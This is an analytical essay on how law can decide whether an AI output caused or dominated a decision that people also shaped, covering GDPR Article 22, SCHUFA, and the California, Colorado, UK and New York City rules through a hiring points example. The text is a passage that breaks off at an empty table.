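# Deciding when an AI system caused or dominated a decision that people also shaped

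## Decisions with several causes, and three questions about the AI's part

Employers, lenders, insurers and public agencies now make many decisions about people by combining the output of an AI system with human judgement, fixed rules and other evidence. A person who loses a job or a benefit this way may ask whether the AI was to blame. They may be asking whether the AI's output changed the result, whether it counted for more than any other factor, or whether somebody owes compensation. Lawmakers, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed conflicting ways to answer these questions.

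In an invented hiring example, an employer adds up points from three inputs to decide which candidates advance. An AI component (one AI tool whose output enters a decision along with other inputs) scores the application, and its output is worth 40 points. An interviewer's assessment is worth 35 and a reference check is worth 25. Each input adds all its points if it is favourable and none if it is unfavourable. A candidate needs at least 51 of the 100 points to advance.

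| AI score (40) | Interviewer (35) | Reference check (25) | Total | Result | Inputs whose reversal would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Favourable | Favourable | 100 | Advances | None |
| Favourable | Favourable | Unfavourable | 75 | Advances | AI, interviewer |
| Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable | 65 | Advances | AI, reference |
| Unfavourable | Favourable | Favourable | 60 | Advances | Interviewer, reference |
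| Favourable | Unfavourable | Unfavourable | 40 | Rejected | Interviewer, reference |
| Unfavourable | Favourable | Unfavourable | 35 | Rejected | AI, reference |
| Unfavourable | Unfavourable | Favourable | 25 | Rejected | AI, interviewer |
| Unfavourable | Unfavourable | Unfavourable | 0 | Rejected | None |

No input reaches 51 points alone, but any two together do, so the rule works as a majority vote despite the unequal points. Each input can reverse the result in four of the eight rows, and the employer could change the points to 34, 33 and 33 without changing any outcome.

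### How an AI output enters a decision

Here the AI output enters the decision as a score, which is about the simplest case. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from January 2027, also lists outputs that constrain, rank, recommend or classify. The draft rules in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) add outputs that set a threshold or screen the data a decision-maker sees. In some of these cases, the AI's influence would not appear in a table of points.

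Filtering is the clearest example. Suppose an employer receives a thousand applications and an AI tool passes a hundred of them to the interviewer. The other nine hundred candidates get no interview or reference check, however carefully the interviewer assesses the hundred. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, argue that automation early in a process can rule out later outcomes despite human input, and that it is then unclear where "the decision" took place. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing their article for Jotwell in 2022, noted that a process can have human input in general and still leave some people without it.

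An AI tool can decide some cases alone and advise a person on others, depending on how confident its output is. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, model a system in which a confident output directly determines the outcome, while an uncertain one goes to a person who sees both the original data and the output.

It matters whether a person sees the AI's recommendation before or after forming a judgment. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes two common workflows. In an AI-first workflow, the person sees the recommendation and then accepts or rejects it. In a human-first workflow, the person must make a provisional decision before seeing it. According to the research the paper reviews, people decide faster and more confidently in the AI-first workflow, while the human-first one helps reduce over-reliance on wrong recommendations.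 If the interviewer in the hiring example reads the AI score before marking the candidate, some of the interviewer's 35 points may reflect the AI's view.

A default is a recommendation that takes effect unless somebody stops it. Rick Wagner, a Colorado trial attorney, gives a hypothetical example in Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026). A health insurer uses an AI tool to flag claims for extra scrutiny. The tool is officially advisory, but the adjusters have heavy caseloads and their managers grade them on efficiency. The insurer routinely delays or denies a flagged claim unless the adjuster writes down why the flag should be ignored. The adjuster formally makes the decision, but disagreeing with the tool takes extra time.

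Colorado's act does not cover tools that people use solely to summarise information, and the evidence on whether that is safe is mixed. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used language models to summarise the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, along with versions of the same records with the gender swapped. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any measure, but summaries by Google's Gemma played down women's needs more often than men's. The study compared summaries and not care decisions, so it shows how a summary could tilt a decision but not that one did.

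The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. Technical specialists checked every summary before the pilot and removed 9% of them as inaccurate or incomplete, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page. Of the people who used the remaining summaries, 23% said they were not fully confident in them. In another written answer, *Asylum*, the minister Norris (2026) called the tool an aid to case working and said that decision-makers cannot use it to decide a claim. That is true of the final step, but it does not settle how much an official who relies on a summary would miss if the summary left something out.

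Finally, an AI output can overrule a person. Under the hiring rule, the AI score cannot overrule the interviewer by itself, but it can when combined with a bad reference, because a candidate whom only the interviewer favours has 35 points and goes no further. If the employer added a rule that an unfavourable AI score ends the application, the AI would have a veto, and "40 points out of 100" would badly understate its role.

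### Whether the AI output caused the outcome

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test: they ask whether the outcome would have happened without the factor in question. The candidate with a good AI score and a good interview advances with 75 points. Without the AI's 40 points, the candidate would have had only 35 and would not have advanced, so the AI score was a but-for cause. The interview was one too. A decision can have several but-for causes, so finding one does not rule out others.

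The but-for test has trouble with overdetermined outcomes, which have more causes than they needed. The standard example, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, is two fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have burned it down, so under the test neither fire caused the loss. Courts reject this conclusion as absurd.

The candidate with 100 points is in a similar position. Removing any one input leaves at least 60 points, so the candidate still advances and no input is a but-for cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this structure, in which any two of three factors suffice, a "mixed" case, and notes that Anglo-American law imposes liability there too. One well-known fix for the but-for test counts a factor as a cause if it was a necessary element of some sufficient set of actual conditions (a NESS cause).

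Another difficulty is that the test does not specify what to imagine in the missing factor's place. "Without the AI" could sensibly mean either that the AI score was favourable or that the employer never used the AI tool. The candidate with a good reference and nothing else was rejected on 25 points. On the first reading, the total would have been 65 and the candidate would have advanced, so the AI score was a but-for cause of the rejection. On the second, if the employer had asked for the same 51% of the remaining 60 points, the candidate would have needed 30.6 points and still had 25, so the AI score made no difference.

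### Whether the AI output outweighed the other factors

Whether the AI outweighs the other factors depends on whether they are counted separately or together. In the hiring example, the AI's 40 points exceed the interviewer's 35 and the reference check's 25, but not their combined 60. A predominance threshold, meaning a legal rule that counts AI only if its influence exceeds that of the other factors, could use either comparison. The AI would meet the threshold if the factors were counted separately, but not if they were combined.

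An input's published weight also doesn't settle whether it caused the result for a particular person. In the 65-point row, the reference check carries the fewest points but is still a but-for cause of the candidate's success. In the 60-point row, the AI score carries the most points, yet the candidate advances despite it.

The Colorado act covers an AI system's output only if it is more than a "de minimis" factor (one too slight for the law to count). In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law put out two draft standards for comment. Under one, a factor does not become de minimis simply because others played a more significant role, while under the other, it may be de minimis if independent factors played a significantly larger role. The act's wording does not settle the question, so an employer could face different duties for the same hiring process depending on which draft the department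 adopts.

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) count an actor as causally responsible if it was a cause of the outcome, even if it was not the only cause or the most important one. This avoids a long philosophical argument about what makes one cause more important than another. But it is less useful to a legislature that wants to exempt minor uses of AI, which needs some line between large and small contributions.

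### Who answers for the result

Knowing all the causes of a decision would not show who should pay, apologise or change their practice. Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, separate four senses of responsibility. Causal responsibility means being a cause of what happened. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Legal liability means that someone can be punished or made to pay compensation. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone can fairly be asked to justify what they did, and perhaps whether they deserve blame for it.

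On their account, causation is necessary for legal liability and moral responsibility but sufficient for neither. To win a negligence claim, for instance, a claimant must also show that the other party owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the harm fell within the scope of that duty. Moral responsibility also requires that the actor could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. An interviewer whose honest low mark helped cause a rejection may have done nothing wrong.

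Can the AI system itself be responsible? Porter and colleagues say it can be only in the causal sense, or in the thin sense of having a task. No legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and Porter and colleagues do not consider them moral agents either, because AI systems cannot choose to act differently. Qi and colleagues assign part of the responsibility for some errors to the AI, and part to whoever designed the mechanism for calling in a human. This may help diagnose a faulty system, but an AI system cannot pay damages, so an injured person would still need to find a person or organisation to sue.

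*What's my role?* (2024), on responsibility for AI in safety-critical systems, points out that someone can be vicariously responsible for harm without having helped cause it. The typical case is an employer who must pay compensation for a wrong that an employee committed at work. This seems to conflict with the claim that liability always requires causation, but the two are consistent if the claim means only that somebody's wrongful act must have caused the harm, even when the law makes someone else pay for it.

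### Coverage by a statute and liability for harm

Many AI laws impose duties on an organisation before anyone has shown harm. Coverage means a statute's duties apply to a given use of AI, and liability means a legal duty to compensate for harm or pay a penalty. The Colorado act handles coverage and liability in separate sections.

A deployer (the party that uses an AI tool to make decisions) must tell people that it uses one, keep records for at least three years, and explain an adverse decision within thirty days, including the AI's role. The person affected can then ask for human review, which the deployer must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. These duties apply when the AI output "materially influences" the decision, and only the state attorney general can enforce them. Developers, the parties that build or supply the tools, must give deployers documentation.

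Liability for discrimination comes from other law. The Colorado General Assembly provided that developers and deployers may be liable under the state's anti-discrimination statutes, with responsibility divided according to their relative fault, and that compliance with the act is no defence. An employer in the hiring example could therefore give every notice on time and still lose a discrimination case, or break the notice rules while treating every candidate fairly. If the act didn't cover the employer's AI tool, the candidate would still have their existing rights.

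### Five positions and four disagreements

Five positions compete over how law should treat decisions of this kind:

- Cover only decisions in which AI replaces human judgement. The hiring rule then falls outside, provided that the interviewer and whoever checks references really do form their own views.
- Cover AI that outweighs every other factor. The 40-point score qualifies against each other input taken singly and fails against both together.
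- Cover any AI input that made a real contribution, even where other inputs contributed more.
- Divide responsibility into shares. A common formula is the Shapley value, a factor's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be added.
- Hold the organisation responsible for the whole decision, since the employer chose the tool, the points and the threshold.

Their supporters disagree about whether anyone can measure an AI component's influence when a decision doesn't give each factor a fixed number of points, and about whether human reviewers judge independently or mostly follow the AI's output. They also disagree about whether the burden of proving that influence falls on the person affected, who seldom has the records, or on the organisation, which does. Finally, they disagree about whether predominance thresholds reward splitting, which means dividing AI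 influence among several components so that none crosses the threshold alone.

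## The case for covering only decisions in which AI replaces human judgement

The narrowest of the five positions would apply special duties only to decisions that no person really made. For example, an employer whose software rejects applicants automatically would have to tell them so and let them appeal, but would not have these duties if a manager read the software's output and then decided. Discrimination law would still apply in both cases.

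The main argument is that when an AI tool filters out a job candidate on its own, nobody has considered the application and nobody can explain the judgement. If an interviewer had marked the candidate down, the candidate could ask why, the interviewer could reconsider, and a court could question the interviewer. The remedies in these laws mostly bring a person back into the decision. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, someone subject to an automated decision can often demand human intervention, put their point of view and contest the result. Those rights add less for a candidate whom a person has already assessed.

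Supporters also say the line is easy to apply. An employer usually knows whether a person makes a decision, but may not know how much an AI score contributed to it. When California narrowed its rules in 2025, one commenter welcomed the change as a "more workable threshold" that would give companies and consumers more certainty, according to the comment summaries in the California Privacy Protection Agency's response document, CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*. A definition that covered every tool that informs a decision would presumably include spreadsheets, and other commenters thought even the narrowed definition might cover hiring platforms, inventory systems and software that works out who gets a routine bonus.

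The US Chamber of Commerce, a federation representing more than three million businesses, made a similar case against Colorado's draft rules. In the Chamber's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (automated decision-making technology), Crenshaw (2026) argued that the stricter of two draft standards would cover almost any AI output that a decision-maker reads and happens to agree with. Crenshaw objected that the person might have reached the same conclusion from other evidence, and that "correlation between an ADMT output and a decision does not establish causation". This is a fair point, since a strong candidate may get both a good AI score and a good interview because both respond to the same strengths. Crenshaw also predicted that small businesses might give up AI tools or leave the Colorado market, but offered no figures for this.

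The Chamber doesn't fully hold the replacement view. It asked Colorado to adopt the other draft standard, under which an output counts if it was a "substantial factor", so a tool could be covered even if a person took part in the decision. Elsewhere it wanted less coverage than the replacement view would give, asking for exemptions for credit underwriting that federal law already regulates and for "threshold-based eligibility checks". But the GDPR's example of an automated decision is the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and a threshold check that nobody reviews has no responsible person either. A human's choice of age limit doesn't help an applicant whose date of birth is wrong in the software.

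### GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR is the best-known law of this type. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out three conditions that must all hold for the article to apply.

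There must first be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but under recital 71 (part of the explanatory preamble) it includes "a measure" that significantly affects someone, so it covers more than formal rulings.

The decision must then rest solely on automated processing. Profiling is a kind of automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work, their finances or their reliability. An employer can profile an applicant without breaching Article 22 if a person then makes the decision. The article doesn't state how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated, and this is hard to determine.

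The last condition concerns the decision's effect on the person. Recital 71 gives two examples, the credit refusal mentioned above and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". An automated choice of advertisement would normally affect the person much less.

When all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. The CJEU called this a "prohibition in principle", which means the person need not object first. An organisation can automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must offer at least human intervention, a chance to comment and a way to contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. The person can also demand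 "meaningful information about the logic involved".

### How SCHUFA brought influence into the test

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ. SCHUFA, a private German credit information company, had given the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA uses the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to score how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. OQ asked the company to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong.

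SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, and it said that its clients made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to order more disclosure. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

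The CJEU said yes, reading "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Software produced the score, so the processing was automated. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse loans to consumers with low scores "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected OQ significantly, even though another company formally refused the loan.

The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and owed OQ no explanation of its scoring logic. The bank might owe her one, but a bank generally doesn't know how the score works. The scoring would also escape the ban and its safeguards, however strongly banks relied on it.

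The test changed because a different act was treated as the decision. If the decision is the bank's refusal, a conscientious loan officer's involvement might take it outside Article 22. If the decision is the score, the officer's work doesn't affect whether it was solely automated, because no person took part in calculating it. The officer's reliance on the score matters only to how strongly the score affected the applicant. So the wording of Article 22 is still about replacement, but a court applying it to a scoring company now has to consider how much the score influenced the bank.

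The judgment does not make clear how much influence is enough, because its descriptions are not equally demanding: the lender "draws strongly" on the score, a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases", and the score plays a "determining role". A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the result depended on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding about refusals. A scoring company whose clients lend to a third of low-scoring applicants would have trouble telling whether the judgment covers it.

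It is also unclear how far the reasoning extends to an employer that runs its own AI tool. The employer can't as easily say that somebody else holds the information, so that part of the gap mostly disappears. But the employer could still call its scoring a preparatory step and point to a manager who signs off on the results. The CJEU was worried about that kind of avoidance too.

### The AI Act's exemption and its exception for profiling

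The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists uses of AI that are normally "high-risk" and carry duties such as risk management and human oversight. The list includes tools for screening job applications and evaluating candidates. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

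To qualify for the exemption, the system must be intended for at least one of four kinds of work. It may carry out a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by vacancy, or improve something a person has already finished, such as the wording of interview notes. It may look for patterns in earlier human decisions, as long as it isn't meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. Or it may do a preparatory task for an assessment. Because all four depend on intended use, the developer can claim the exemption before any employer has used the system. An employer might later rely on a "preparatory" output much more than the developer expected.

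A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise qualify for the exemption. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, so a tool that scores candidates on their likely performance would stay high-risk even if interviewers often ignored it. Like the replacement test, this rule is fairly clear and avoids measuring influence, but it errs towards covering too much instead of too little.

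The European Commission proposed amendments to both laws in November 2025. The biggest proposed change to the AI Act was a delay to the high-risk duties, originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, and the Parliament adopted its first-reading position on 16 June, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

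The GDPR amendments have moved more slowly. The Commission wanted Article 22 to state that an organisation may automate a decision under the article's conditions even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft of the Council's first compromise text then left the change out. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the two packages had "diverged sharply" by June 2026, when only the AI part had a provisional deal.

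### California's regulations

California started with a broad definition and narrowed it twice. In 2023, its privacy agency, the CPPA, proposed to cover any system that facilitates human decision-making "in whole or in part", according to the National Law Review. The agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) covered technology that replaced human decision-making or "substantially" facilitated it, meaning its output was a "key factor" in a person's decision. One of the agency's examples was a score that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor, according to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. The 40-point AI score in the hiring example might well have qualified.

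In May 2025, CPPA changed "substantially facilitate" to "substantially replace". According to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency wanted to focus "at this time" on a higher-risk use of the technology, simplify matters for businesses and move closer to other jurisdictions' laws. The agency added that it might revisit the definition, and it did not conclude that tools which merely assist people are harmless.

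The final rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the central definitions in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025). A technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision "without human involvement". For there to be human involvement, a reviewer must meet three requirements:

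- The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- The reviewer analyses the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
- The reviewer has authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Some businesses asked the agency, in their comments, to treat these requirements as met if a reviewer was equipped to analyse outputs "when appropriate", without looking at each result. The agency refused, although it said that a reviewer need not study "all" the information. It also refused to exempt the search-term software that recruiters use to narrow a pool of applicants, because a business could use it to make a significant decision with no person involved.

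Some commenters wanted the rules to be narrower still. One argued, in a submission CPPA published, that "automated decisionmaking" was a European legal term for decisions based solely on automated processing. The agency answered similar comments by saying that California's statute isn't limited to "solely" automated decisions. The European comparison also helped businesses less than it seemed to, because the CJEU had decided SCHUFA about a year before the agency opened formal comments on its draft.

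A covered business must assess the risks of its tool, notify people before using it and explain its use on request. It must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that this last requirement doesn't apply to an employer that uses the tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A rejected applicant may therefore have a right to information about a fully automated decision but no right to have a person reconsider it. This counts against the argument that narrow laws restore human judgement to decisions made by AI.

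### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and the new provisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. So the system's influence matters in the UK as well, but only as evidence of whether the human involvement was meaningful.

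The act contains no checklist like California's, but ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement in particular cases. A separate, weaker test applies to the intelligence services. Under it, a decision is "entirely" automated only if the process gives no person an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence it. An official who could have intervened but never did would therefore be enough to stop a decision from counting as entirely automated, though probably not enough to meet the general test for meaningful involvement.

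The UK clarified the line but also relaxed the rules that depend on it. Organisations can now automate significant decisions in most cases if they provide information, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter rules apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the solicitor Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards. When the law was still a bill, the legal charity Public Law Project objected that it would remove people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement, except where sensitive data are used.

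### Applying the tests to the hiring example

The table shows how the three data protection laws would probably treat different uses of the AI score, assuming each law applies to the employer.

| How the employer uses the AI score | GDPR Article 22 | California | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants before anyone looks at them | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Adds it to the other two inputs; the interviewer never sees it | Probably outside | Unclear | Probably outside |
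| Gives it to a manager, who studies all three inputs and can overrule the total | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Gives it to an interviewer, who always copies it; nobody reviews the total | Probably inside | Inside | Probably inside |

The second row is the hiring rule as it stands. The interviewer and the person who checks references contribute 60 of the 100 points, so it would be strange to say the AI tool replaced human judgement. But California's definition of human involvement requires somebody to analyse the AI output and have authority to change the decision. An interviewer who never sees the AI score doesn't do this, and if the employer just adds up the points, nobody else does either. Read literally, California's rule could bring this employer into scope *because* its interviewer works independently of the AI. The employer could reply that a process containing an interview is not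 a decision "without human involvement" in any ordinary sense. The safest course would be to have a manager review all three inputs.

In the last row, the interviewer's 35 points always go the same way as the AI's 40, so a candidate gets at least 75 points with a favourable AI score and at most 25 with an unfavourable one. The AI score therefore determines every outcome, regardless of the reference check, even though the employer's published weights haven't changed.

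SCHUFA could also change the answer in the second row if an outside company supplied the AI score. Of the four combinations with an unfavourable score, three end in rejection. If all four were equally common, the rejection rate would be 75%, short of "almost all cases". The rate might be much higher in a real applicant pool, because candidates with low AI scores may also tend to interview badly. A court would need the employer's actual results, and even those wouldn't show whether the score caused the rejections or merely predicted them.

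### The nominal reviewer

The main objection to the replacement view is that an organisation can escape its duties by adding a person who does very little. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) told California's agency that its definition ignored research showing that people over-rely on automated systems. Other commenters said that companies could "self-certify" out of the rules if a person had "even glancing involvement", and that businesses had already got around New York City's law on automated hiring tools this way.

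Supporters of the narrow view can answer that human involvement has to be meaningful. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on UK practice, says that human review must be "more than a token gesture". California's agency similarly said that its definition set a "performance-based standard", that a business which wrongly treated itself as exempt would be breaking the law, and that analysing an output includes spending the necessary time on it. But the agency declined commenters' request to write "sufficient authority, resources, and time" into the rule, saying that the existing wording already dealt with the problem.

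This deals well with the crudest form of avoidance, since a manager who clicks "approve" without reading anything fails California's test and probably the UK's. Detecting such a failure is harder, because the employer is the first to judge its own reviewers. If it decides that they are good enough, it needn't send applicants the notice that California requires for automated decisions. An applicant who never learns that there was an AI score is unlikely to complain that nobody examined it properly.

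Requiring meaningful involvement also gives up some of the simplicity that made the narrow view attractive. It is easy to check whether a person approved a decision, but much harder to check whether they thought about it. Crenshaw is right that a reviewer who agrees with an AI output hasn't necessarily deferred to it. A thousand agreements in a row would be more suspicious, though an accurate tool and a careful reviewer could also produce them. Applying the replacement view therefore requires evidence about how reviewers behave.

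Even with good reviewers, the special rules would not cover some people whose outcome depended on the AI score. For example, a candidate who impresses the interviewer but has a bad AI score and a bad reference gets 35 points, and a manager studies the file carefully and confirms the rejection. With a good AI score, the candidate would have had 75 points and advanced. Under the replacement view, the employer would owe this candidate no special notice or explanation of the AI score, because a responsible person made the decision. Supporters accept this consequence of a narrow rule, but people who think the AI's contribution matters in itself do not.

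## The case for covering AI that outweighs every other factor

A middle position would apply special duties whenever the AI output counts for more than any other factor, even if a person took a real part in the decision. This covers cases that the replacement view leaves out. In the hiring example, an employer with a careful interviewer may fall outside a replacement test, even though the AI score carries more points than anything else.

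The main argument is that duties should follow the factor that decides the outcome. If an employer relies mostly on an AI score, a flaw in that score will probably do more damage than a similar flaw in the reference checks, so it makes sense to test the score first. A rejected candidate would also usually learn more from hearing about the heaviest factor than a minor one.

Supporters add that minor inputs don't justify expensive duties, since an audit may cost as much for a tool worth 5 points as for one worth 50. The payroll and human resources company ADP welcomed a draft of New York City's hiring-tool rules that covered only tools that were the "primary factor" in a decision (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, 2023). In the same collection, Faegre Drinker warned that an employer with only a few remote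 workers in the city might stop hiring there rather than pay for an audit.

But a factor can look harmless when tested alone and still contribute to a discriminatory result. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, gave an example based on the "four-fifths rule", a US rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose an AI tool passes women at 81% of the rate for men, and human reviewers then do the same with the remaining candidates. Each stage satisfies the rule, but together they select women at about 66% (0.81 × 0.81) of the rate for men, which is below the 80% threshold.

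### How other areas of law rank causes

Supporters can also point out that courts already decide which of several causes was the most important. US workers' compensation schemes pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, and they often handle injuries with more than one cause. For example, a worker with an old back problem might lift a heavy box at work and become unable to do the job.

In Oregon, if a work injury combines with an existing condition like this, the scheme pays only while the injury is the "major contributing cause" of the disability or the need for treatment. Florida's statute defines the major contributing cause as one that is more than 50% responsible compared with all other causes combined, and it requires medical evidence. A worker whose doctor attributes 60% of the disability to the lifting would meet that standard.

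Property insurers face a similar problem when a policy covers one cause of a loss and excludes another. Courts in several US states look for the "efficient proximate cause", roughly the predominant one, and the insurer pays if the policy covers it. In *Sabella v. Wisler* (1963), a sewer pipe leaked under a house built on badly compacted ground, and the house sank. The policy excluded damage from settling, but the California Supreme Court held the insurer liable because the broken pipe had started the settling.

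People can rank the causes in these cases partly because the event is over and only a few are plausible. A doctor can examine the worker, an engineer can inspect the pipe, and a judge can hear both sides before deciding whether someone gets paid. The doctor's 60% is a judgement, not a measurement, but the other side can challenge it.

Even so, causes can't always be ranked. In *Sebo v. American Home Assurance* (2016), rain, hurricane winds and defective construction together ruined a house. The Florida Supreme Court saw no reasonable way to pick out one efficient cause, so it used a rule under which a policy can cover a loss if a covered cause contributed to it, even if that cause wasn't the main one.

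An employer deciding whether to audit an AI tool, by contrast, needs an answer before it uses the tool on perhaps thousands of candidates, and no judge has heard evidence about any of them. If the employer has a written points system, ranking the factors is easier than ranking the causes of a bad back, because a factor worth 40 points outweighs one worth 35. Without a points system, it may well be harder.

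### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has the best-known AI law that ranks factors this way, although the ranking comes from an agency's rule, not the statute. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to employers that use such tools to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

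The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, or gives them above-median scores. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to take any specific action if the results look bad, though they must still obey discrimination law. Several employers can also share one audit, provided each has contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. This weakens the argument from cost, because not every employer has to commission its own audit.

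The statute covers tools that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". "Substantially assist" clearly goes beyond replacement, but the city council didn't say how far. The department, which enforces the law, settled on three cases:

- The employer relies solely on the tool's output and considers no other factors.
- The output is one of several criteria and has more weight than any other.
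- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

The department gave an example of each in a set of slides, the City of New York's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). In the first, software alone determines who gets an interview. In the second, the employer scores applicants using both software and human reviewers, and gives the software more weight. In the third, people choose ten applicants to interview, and the software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

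Screening at any stage counts as an employment decision, so the first example covers an employer that uses software alone to reduce a thousand applicants to a hundred, even if people make every later choice. The third case would cover a rule that an unfavourable AI score ends the application. It probably wouldn't cover a candidate in the hiring example whose AI score and reference together outweigh a good interview, because the employer is adding up points rather than using the AI score to overrule anyone.

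The department published little reasoning for its choice. Its first draft, in September 2022, also covered tools used to "modify" conclusions drawn from other factors. The department dropped that wording in December, saying only that it wanted a "focused" definition, and the final rule kept the narrower version.

"Assist" is an odd word for the most important factor in a decision, since a research assistant can help substantially with a book without contributing more than the author. One could still defend the department by saying that "substantially" has to exclude something, and that an employer with a scoring sheet can easily check which criterion has the most points.

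### Objections from both sides

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit that works on digital rights, made this objection to the first draft in *Proposed Rules to Implement Local Law 144 of 2021* (2022). CDT argued that "substantial" ordinarily means considerable or important, and that the department had no basis in the statute for a narrower reading. It suggested leaving the term undefined or covering any tool whose output is "an important or significant factor in an employment decision".

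CDT also showed that the rule could exclude a tool with 40% of the weight, because another factor had the same weight or slightly more, yet cover a tool with 15% if the employer also used many smaller factors. An employer could avoid the law by giving its AI tool the same weight as an interview, or by using several tools with equal weights.

When the department asked for comments again in January 2023, many critics said the definition didn't match how employers hire. BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, said it was "extremely rare" for a tool to be the only factor, the primary factor or a means of overruling people. Most tools show recruiters a score alongside other information, so an employer or vendor could claim that the score was not the main influence. The employment law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp predicted that employers would describe their decisions as "holistic", with no factor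 weighted above the rest, and that this would be hard to disprove. The firm asked the department to delete the comparison of weights and restore "or modify".

Two members of the council that had passed the law also objected. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired its technology committee, said the draft would exempt most of the companies the law was meant to regulate. Selvena Brooks-Powers, the council's majority whip, said it covered only tools that "fully replace, or 'overrule,'" human decisions, although people always play some part in hiring. Brooks-Powers's objection overlooks the second case, which covers tools used alongside people. But the second case won't help much if employers rarely assign weights.

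Business groups mostly wanted a narrower rule. An unnamed client of the law firm Gibson Dunn and TechNet, a network of technology executives, both proposed covering a tool only if its weight was *substantially* greater than that of any other criterion. The US Chamber of Commerce asked the department to delete the second and third cases, which would have left only sole reliance, a test at least as narrow as the replacement view. The department kept all three cases as it had drafted them in December.

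### More than any other factor, or more than all of them together

New York's second case is a plurality test, in which the AI must have more weight than any other single factor. Under a majority test, it would need more weight than all the other factors combined. Florida's definition of a major contributing cause is a majority test.

The table applies both tests to the hiring example and to other sets of weights. The second, third and fourth rows illustrate points from CDT and Data & Society, a research institute that also commented on the New York rule.

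| Weights out of 100 | Plurality test | Majority test |
|---|---|---|
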